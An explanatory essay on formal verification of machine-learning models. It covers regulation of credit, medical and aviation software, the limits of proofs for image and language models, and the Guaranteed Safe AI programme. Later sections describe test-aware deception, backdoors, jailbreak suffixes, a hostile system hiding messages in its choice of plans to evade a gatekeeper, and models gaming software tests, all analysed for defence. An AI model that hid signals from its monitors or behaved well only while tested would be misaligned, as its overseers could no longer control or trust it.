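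Technical standards may eventually supply the details. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard from 2023, already describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness. It was written for neural networks, so it is a weak basis for preferring tree ensembles.

Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the bank or authority for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right.

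Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, including many credit decisions. Lenders may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

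Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have given these provisions more weight. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a woman had been refused a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the rules can apply to a company that only sells scores.

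In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the customer's interests against the agency's.

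Publishing 800 trees is therefore unlikely to satisfy the law. The court made a more useful suggestion, which was to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the 40-year-old with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been below 10.

A lender can check that sentence without a verifier by changing the debt to 9 and running the model again, which works equally well for a neural network. Proof becomes useful for stronger statements, such as "no change to your income alone would have been enough", which covers every possible income, or "this is the smallest change that would have worked", which covers every combination of columns. A verifier can establish both for a tree ensemble of moderate size, but the court did not require either.

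Large banks may also use their own credit models to estimate default risk when calculating how much capital they need, but only with their supervisor's permission. The European Central Bank (ECB) revised its guide to these internal models in July 2025 and added a section on machine learning. The ECB wants machine learning models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. The guide sets out how the ECB understands the law and is not itself law, but a bank that wants permission has good reason to follow it.

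That second condition makes accuracy part of the legal argument. A bank could use the average benchmark gap between foundation models and boosted trees to justify much more complexity, but the tiny gap between trees and an ordinary network in the older study of consumer credit would justify hardly any. The ECB's condition applies to trees as well, so a bank that uses 800 trees should be able to show what it gains from them over a scorecard.

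### Clinical software and aircraft

American law gives developers of medical software a direct incentive to make it readable. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, but many tools that work with tables of patient data can still qualify.

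The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) last revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions are in the statute. The revision relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and the validation results.

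An additive model of pneumonia risk fits this condition well, because a doctor can see what each symptom or test result contributed to a patient's score. The developer of an 800-tree ensemble would have a weaker case, because even with a description of the method and the data, the doctor would struggle to check why a particular patient got a high score. A proof that asthma never lowers the predicted risk would reassure the doctor about the model, but it would not show the basis for the recommendation.

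Software that fails the condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, which can mean a review before sale. The agency has authorised many devices that use neural networks, so a developer with a more accurate black box can choose to go through this stricter process.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani first made their case for trees in aviation, where regulators take proof most seriously. These regulators already let developers of conventional aircraft software replace some tests with formal proofs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second edition appeared in 2024, and published a first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. EASA discusses formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model behaves stably, alongside testing and other evidence. It also expects explanations suited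 to the people who operate or investigate the system.

However, EASA's work does little to support choosing trees. The regulator with the strongest interest in proof developed its ideas using a neural network, the kind of model that trees were supposed to replace. In 2023, it published a study with the company Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for machine learning. The study's example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, and the properties examined included robustness and monotonicity.

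### Neutral wording and practical pressure

None of these texts requires formal verification of a tabular model or prescribes trees. One reading is that a lender may use whichever model predicts best, provided it tests the model, monitors it and gives accurate reasons. Regulation B supports this reading because its notices need only name the main factors, which lenders can estimate for any model. The AI Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which counts against choosing a much less accurate model because it is simpler.

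The other reading is that duties to explain decisions favour simpler models in practice, whatever their wording. A lender with a scorecard can read the reasons for a refusal from a table of points. With an ensemble or a network, it has to choose, defend and maintain an attribution method, and under SR 26-2 a large bank would also have more to validate.

The second reading is more realistic about costs, but the pressure it describes favours scorecards and explainable boosting machines. It does not favour 800 trees over a small network, because neither assigns points to each factor and the usual attribution methods work on both. A lender with a large ensemble can cite its proofs as supporting evidence, but would struggle to find a rule in these texts that only such proofs could satisfy.

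| Text | Binding? | Favours a class of model? | Explanation or proof? | Would a verified property help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No, but agencies can act on unsafe practices | No, though complexity adds risk | Neither; interpretability measures are optional | Yes, as evidence of sound design |
| Regulation B | Yes | No, though its methods suit scorecards | Specific reasons | For the rule on older applicants, but simpler methods exist |
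| AI Act, Articles 13, 15 and 86 | Yes, from December 2027 for high-risk duties | No | Explanation, plus evidence of robustness | Yes, for robustness |
| GDPR and the two rulings | Yes | No | Explanation | Only for claims about every possible change |
| ECB guide to internal models | No, but banks need the ECB's permission | No, though performance must justify complexity | Explanation | Possibly, as supporting evidence |
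| FDA guidance on decision support | No, but the statute behind it is | Indirectly, models whose basis a clinician can review | Explanation, for the exemption | Not for the exemption |
| EASA's AI proposals | Not yet | No | Both; formal methods are one option | Yes |

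## Whether the lesson holds for images, language and frontier AI systems

A lender can write down "a higher income never lowers the score" because income has a column of its own. On many tables it gives up little accuracy by using trees, and tools such as SViM can check ensembles as large as the ones it would use. The case for trees needs all three of these facts, which become conditions for any other field:

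1. The inputs have meanings, so people can write down the properties they care about.
2. Some kind of model that people can verify is nearly as accurate as the best alternative.
3. Verifiers can handle models large enough to be useful.

Small neural networks can also meet these conditions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. For a verifier, this rule becomes ranges for five measurements, such as distance and angle, plus a condition on the output. The rule can be that short because each measurement has a meaning by itself.

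Even with tabular data, a verifier can consider inputs that match no real case, a problem Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Suppose a table codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Restricting the verifier to these two values adds a case split for every such column, so people usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then find a "counterexample" at 0.97, a value no applicant can have. Trees mostly avoid this problem, because a tree that splits the column at 0.5 treats 0.97 as a yes, while a network's output can keep changing as the input moves from 0 to 1. But if three such columns code marital status, the verifier can find counterexamples for either kind of model in which the applicant is single and married at once.

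### Images

We can learn almost nothing about what a picture shows from the brightness of a single pixel. Varshney and colleagues illustrate how this affects counterexamples, using a tree ensemble trained on handwritten digits. In one pair of images that differed only in a chosen set of pixels, the ensemble classified the first as a 3 and the second as an 8, although both were meaningless blobs. In another pair, which was closer to the training data, both images looked like a 3, but changing 20 pixels made the ensemble confident that the second was an 8.

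Both pairs are valid counterexamples, but only a person looking at them can tell that the second reveals a fault and the first doesn't. In the census table, a rule about two columns would have excluded the woman listed as a husband. Nobody can write a comparable rule that excludes blobs. The property is also doubtful, because a few pixels of ink in the right places can close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8.

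For a driverless car, the important property is something like "if there is a pedestrian in the picture, the network reports one". To check this, a verifier would need a definition of "there is a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. But pedestrians can be near or far, in any part of the picture, in a raincoat or half hidden behind a van, and no set of brightness ranges includes all of them and excludes lamp posts. A program that could identify exactly the pictures with pedestrians would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the manufacturer would use it instead of the network.

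Cordeiro and colleagues make a more general point. A specification should cover only the inputs that a model will actually meet, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, which leads back to local robustness. If $\hat{x}$ is a known picture, $x$ an altered copy and $f$ the network, the property is

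$$\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\epsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \|f(\hat{x})-f(x)\|\le\delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the alteration and $\delta$ limits the effect on the output. The formula needs only a distance between two lists of numbers, so it works for any picture. It doesn't mention pedestrians, though. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in a photograph and in every slightly altered copy satisfies it perfectly. And if the camera turns slightly, the whole picture shifts and many pixels change by far more than $\epsilon$.

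Even this limited guarantee costs a lot of accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and the best ordinary networks classify more than 99% of its test images correctly. De Palma and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained networks on it with verification in mind. These are approximate results for one of their methods, with brightness measured on a scale from 0 to 255:

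| Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Provably correct under every such change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 8 | 54% | 35% |

A change of 2 is barely visible, but a manufacturer that wanted proofs that such changes would not alter the network's classifications would have to accept a network that misclassifies one in five unaltered pictures.

Verifiers for image networks are getting faster, though more at finding faults than at proving there are none. Tools such as α,β-CROWN split the problem into cases when their bounds are too loose. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) changes the order in which a verifier checks these cases. Its tool, Oliva, starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by the bound and by how many times it has already split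 the problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems involving five networks. Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. It did especially well on false properties, because one real counterexample ends the search. If a property is true, Oliva still has to work through every case.

Switching to trees does not rescue the argument. Zhou and Feng (2017), in *Deep Forest*, developed a method that stacks random forests in layers, and compared it with other models on CIFAR-10:

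| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet, a network designed for images | 93.6% |
| Deep forest, best version | 69.0% |
| Random forest | 50.2% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 42.2% |

The random forest beat the ordinary network, so the gap also depends on the type of network. ResNet applies the same small pattern detectors across the picture and can recognize a cat's ear wherever it appears. A tree tests one pixel at a time, and the results can change when the cat moves slightly to the left. On handwritten digits, which are centred and all the same size, a random forest reached 96.8%. Trees therefore do reasonably well on images when each pixel has a fairly constant role, as a column does in a table.

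Engineers can still prove something about the rest of the car. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a safety proof into three steps. The first shows that the network has some property, the second that this gives the component around it a property people can understand, and the third that the component's property makes the whole system safe. A verifier could prove that the car brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian within 20 metres, because "reported" and "20 metres" have exact meanings in the control software. The manufacturer has no proof that the network reports every pedestrian, and has to rely on tests for that.

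### Language

The properties people want from a language model depend on more than its words, even though words, unlike pixels, have meanings. "The bridge is open" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. A list of cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when mixed protects one reader and helps another hurt somebody. Truthfulness depends on the state of the world and harmlessness on what readers do, so a verifier cannot establish either from the model alone. The same was true of Amsterdam's share of wrongful flags, which depended on who applied.

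Robustness to small changes is a poor substitute here too, because adding "not" to a question barely changes the text but should often reverse the answer.

In mathematics and programming, "true" has an exact meaning, so people can define what makes a system truthful. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. They prove that, under their strict definitions, no system can be accurate, be trusted to be accurate and always match human ability at the same time.

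The argument is related to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. It uses a program that runs the AI system on the question "will this program stop?" and then does the opposite of what the system predicts. If the system declines to answer, the program runs forever. Any prediction would be false, so an accurate system must decline. A person who trusts the system can therefore conclude that the program never stops, but the system cannot give that answer without making it false. Few users will ever ask such a question. The result matters more as a warning that even "never says anything false" conflicts with other things people want once somebody defines it exactly.

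Narrower properties are easier to guarantee. Developers can guarantee that a model's output follows a fixed format, such as a form with certain fields, by using a short program outside the model to block every next word that would break the format. This does not guarantee that the contents of the form are correct.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) gives a guarantee against attackers who add gibberish to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. The method removes tokens (words or parts of words) from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if any version is flagged. If an attacker adds 20 tokens, whatever they are, removing 20 leaves the original request, so the method blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

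With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered more than 90% of the harmful requests in the test. Llama 2 has at least 7 billion weights, far too many for the exact verifiers described earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on their values. The proof also needs no definition of harm, because it treats the filter's verdict on the original request as correct. It therefore gives no guarantee for harmful requests that the filter doesn't recognize in their original form.

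### Proofs about small transformers

Proofs that do examine the weights have covered much smaller models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained to return the largest of $K$ numbers, a task called Max-of-K. They proved lower bounds on accuracy, meaning that a model is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. They applied 102 proof strategies to models from 151 random seeds and tested four values of $K$.

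The simplest strategy is to run the model on every input. If there are 64 possible numbers and $K$ is 4, that means $64^4$, or about 17 million runs, which a computer can manage. With $K=20$ there are about $10^{36}$ inputs, too many to run. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Suppose we can tell from the weights that the model always gives more attention to larger numbers. The proof can then consider each pair of a largest number and its nearest rival, at most 4,096 pairs, and assume the worst about the other numbers. This makes the proof much shorter, but it may certify a lower accuracy than the model has, because the worst case for a given pair may rarely occur.

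Gross and colleagues found this trade-off across their strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding brought the proved accuracy closer to the true accuracy. A verifier can check an ensemble of 800 trees by searching through cases, without anyone understanding them. That search is infeasible for a transformer, so a proof may be impossible until somebody has worked out what the model does.

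The main obstacle they identify is "compounding structureless errors". A proof replaces part of the model with a simple description, then has to put an upper limit on the effect of whatever the description leaves out. If the remainder has no pattern, the proof must assume the worst case. Suppose every layer could double an error. A remainder of 0.001 in the first layer would grow to about 1 after ten layers, which is large enough to overwhelm the prediction. Language models have dozens of layers and do far more than pick the largest number.

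Another problem with large models is that the mathematical model may differ from the one that runs. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 would give 101. VoTE could copy the rounding of a tree ensemble exactly. Large networks, however, run in parallel on graphics processors, where the order of operations can vary between machines and even between runs. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found inputs for which the rounded network violates a certificate that is valid for the same network in exact arithmetic.

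Even if someone solved these problems, tree ensembles would still not meet the accuracy condition for language. None comes close to a transformer at writing or answering questions, so a developer who insisted on trees would have no usable product to verify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still want proofs for the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can never be enough for such systems. Testers had months to examine ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A developer could also hide a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding, and a capable system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

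Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm, that holds as long as the world model is right.

Consider an AI system that controls the water level in a tank. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. According to the world model, rain adds between 0 and 5 each hour, and a simple backup controller can always drain at least as much as the rain adds. Each hour the AI system proposes an amount of water, $u$, to let in. If the level is $L$, the verifier accepts the proposal only when

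$$L+u+5\le 100,$$

and otherwise the backup controller takes over. At a level of 80, the verifier accepts any amount up to 15. If the level starts at or below 100, it stays there after every accepted proposal, and the backup controller never raises it. The level therefore never exceeds 100, whatever the AI system proposes.

That proof doesn't use any of the network's weights, so it would hold for a transformer of any size, even one whose proposals were aimed at flooding the building. It does assume that the rain stays below 5, and a storm that added 12 could break the guarantee even if the proof had no mistakes. The engineers can assume up to 20 instead, but the verifier will then reject many useful proposals.

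Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal with civil engineering. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but engineers still estimate loads and add safety margins, and they do not prove that a bridge will hold every lorry that crosses it.

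They make a stronger case about the limits of testing, and even understate them. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without needing help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that failed exactly that often on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. A company would need about three million miles without a failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and it would have to repeat the test if other drivers began to behave differently.

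### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models, not to the world. Engineers can limit the rainfall in a tank's world model, but nobody has a comparable model of a human body or a society. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model only has to be sound, meaning that whatever actually happens lies within the range it allows. The tank's model allows a rainfall of 3, so it is sound if it rains 3, even though it never predicted that amount.

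Critics had used DNA synthesis as an example, arguing that predicting whether a new virus was harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is beyond current abilities. The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is very far beyond them. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares asking for such a check to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

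Another weakness of Ammann's suggestion is that a proof about cell entry would miss DNA that encodes a toxin, which can harm people without any virus entering their cells. A cautious model is sound only if its designers have thought of every route to harm, which is least likely in the fields where people most want a guarantee.

Steve Omohundro, who helped write the original proposal, defends a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would make nothing else. Engineers would only have to prove that nobody can bypass the list, while the board would judge what is harmful. Omohundro also concedes that directly verifying a transformer is unlikely to be practical. He would let it run any computation and put a "gatekeeper" between its output and the world, as in the tank.

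A hostile system might still misuse a gatekeeper by hiding messages in its choices. If 1,024 plans all pass the check, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, enough to communicate with an accomplice over time. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one, so that the system can only give it or refuse. However, few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution. As a fallback, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

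Human behaviour is even harder to specify. A reader of the reply asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Ammann does not claim that the approach can do this, and writes that it is not suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do. It fits electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems whose behaviour scientists already understand well.

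This concession supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, in another comment, that advocates cite general AI to argue that guarantees are urgent, but closed and well-understood systems to argue that they are possible. He considers claims of useful guarantees beyond such systems "risible" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter found it unfair to call the work vaporware less than a year after the proposal appeared. That was a reasonable defence in early 2025, but the research since then is a better guide to which version is making progress.

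### The British research programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple designed, is the largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build international agreement that powerful systems should act only through gatekeepers.

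The programme changed direction in November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to train specialized models for the work, because he thought ordinary frontier models could soon do it. He also thought he would probably reject every applicant for that part of the funding.

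In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that ARIA redirected the £18 million it had set aside towards tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser. Ammann also acknowledges in the plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

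Cybersecurity meets the three conditions far better than human biology does. A program's inputs and outputs have exact definitions, and verified software can be good enough for real use. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood determined attacks, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Such a firewall would make an attack by an AI system harder, but verifying it would prove nothing about the AI system itself. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software as a defence against such attacks but denies that it can replace work on making AI safe.

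### Checking outputs instead of models

The programme's new direction relies on a weaker form of the lesson, which is to verify a model's outputs instead of the model itself. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but it is easy to check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. The check works the same way whether the numbers came from a decision tree, a transformer or a guess.

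Mathematicians can check proofs in a similar way with a proof assistant such as Lean. The theorem and the proof are written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Readers then need to trust the kernel, but not the AI system that wrote the proof. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate of automated provers on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. A prover that fails on more than a third of the problems is still useful, because the kernel rejects its incorrect proofs.

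Developers can apply the method to code by having an AI system write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. ARIA hopes this will also improve training. A model trained on ordinary software tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover every case.

The kernel cannot check whether the specification is what somebody wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI system could prove that it does. The developer also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. For an air traffic system, the specification might run to hundreds of pages, and a similar omission would be much harder to notice. Ammann acknowledges in the plan that people will have to concentrate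 on auditing specifications and assumptions as proofs become easy to produce.

Outputs that describe physical systems can also be easy to check. A *Lyapunov function* assigns a number to every state of a machine, a little like its height above the bottom of a valley. If the number falls at every step until the machine comes to rest, the machine must settle down. A neural network may take a long time to learn such a function for a robot or a power grid. Checking that the number always falls is generally much easier than finding the function, though it can also be difficult when there are many variables.

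Output verification doesn't help a lender much. A reader can check a theorem by checking its proof, but nobody can check on the day of the decision whether an applicant will default. The lender can enforce particular constraints from outside the model, such as the rule on older applicants, but it cannot check whether the refusal was correct. Output verification works best for mathematics and software, where tree ensembles were never a serious alternative. It does little for the predictions about people that made proofs about trees attractive.

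### Networks that are easier to inspect

Another weaker form of the lesson is to keep neural networks but choose designs people can inspect, which is close to Rudin's advice to build a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For a given task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need and studied what remained.

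One task was to close quoted text in a program with the right mark, single or double. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. On such tasks, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

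Making models readable required a much larger sacrifice here than choosing a scorecard for loans. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a training run that would normally cost £10,000 would cost £1 million to £10 million. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability than smaller ones, so the sacrifice may shrink as the methods improve.

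A readable circuit is not yet a proof, because the account of the quotation marks could be right for every example the team tried and still fail on a program with an unusual layout. But the work on Max-of-K suggests that proofs get shorter when people understand the mechanism, and a circuit with a dozen parts leaves much less unexplained, so errors have less room to build up. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before answering, though that text may not reflect everything the model computes. A sparse circuit is better evidence of what the model computes, because it is part of the computation.
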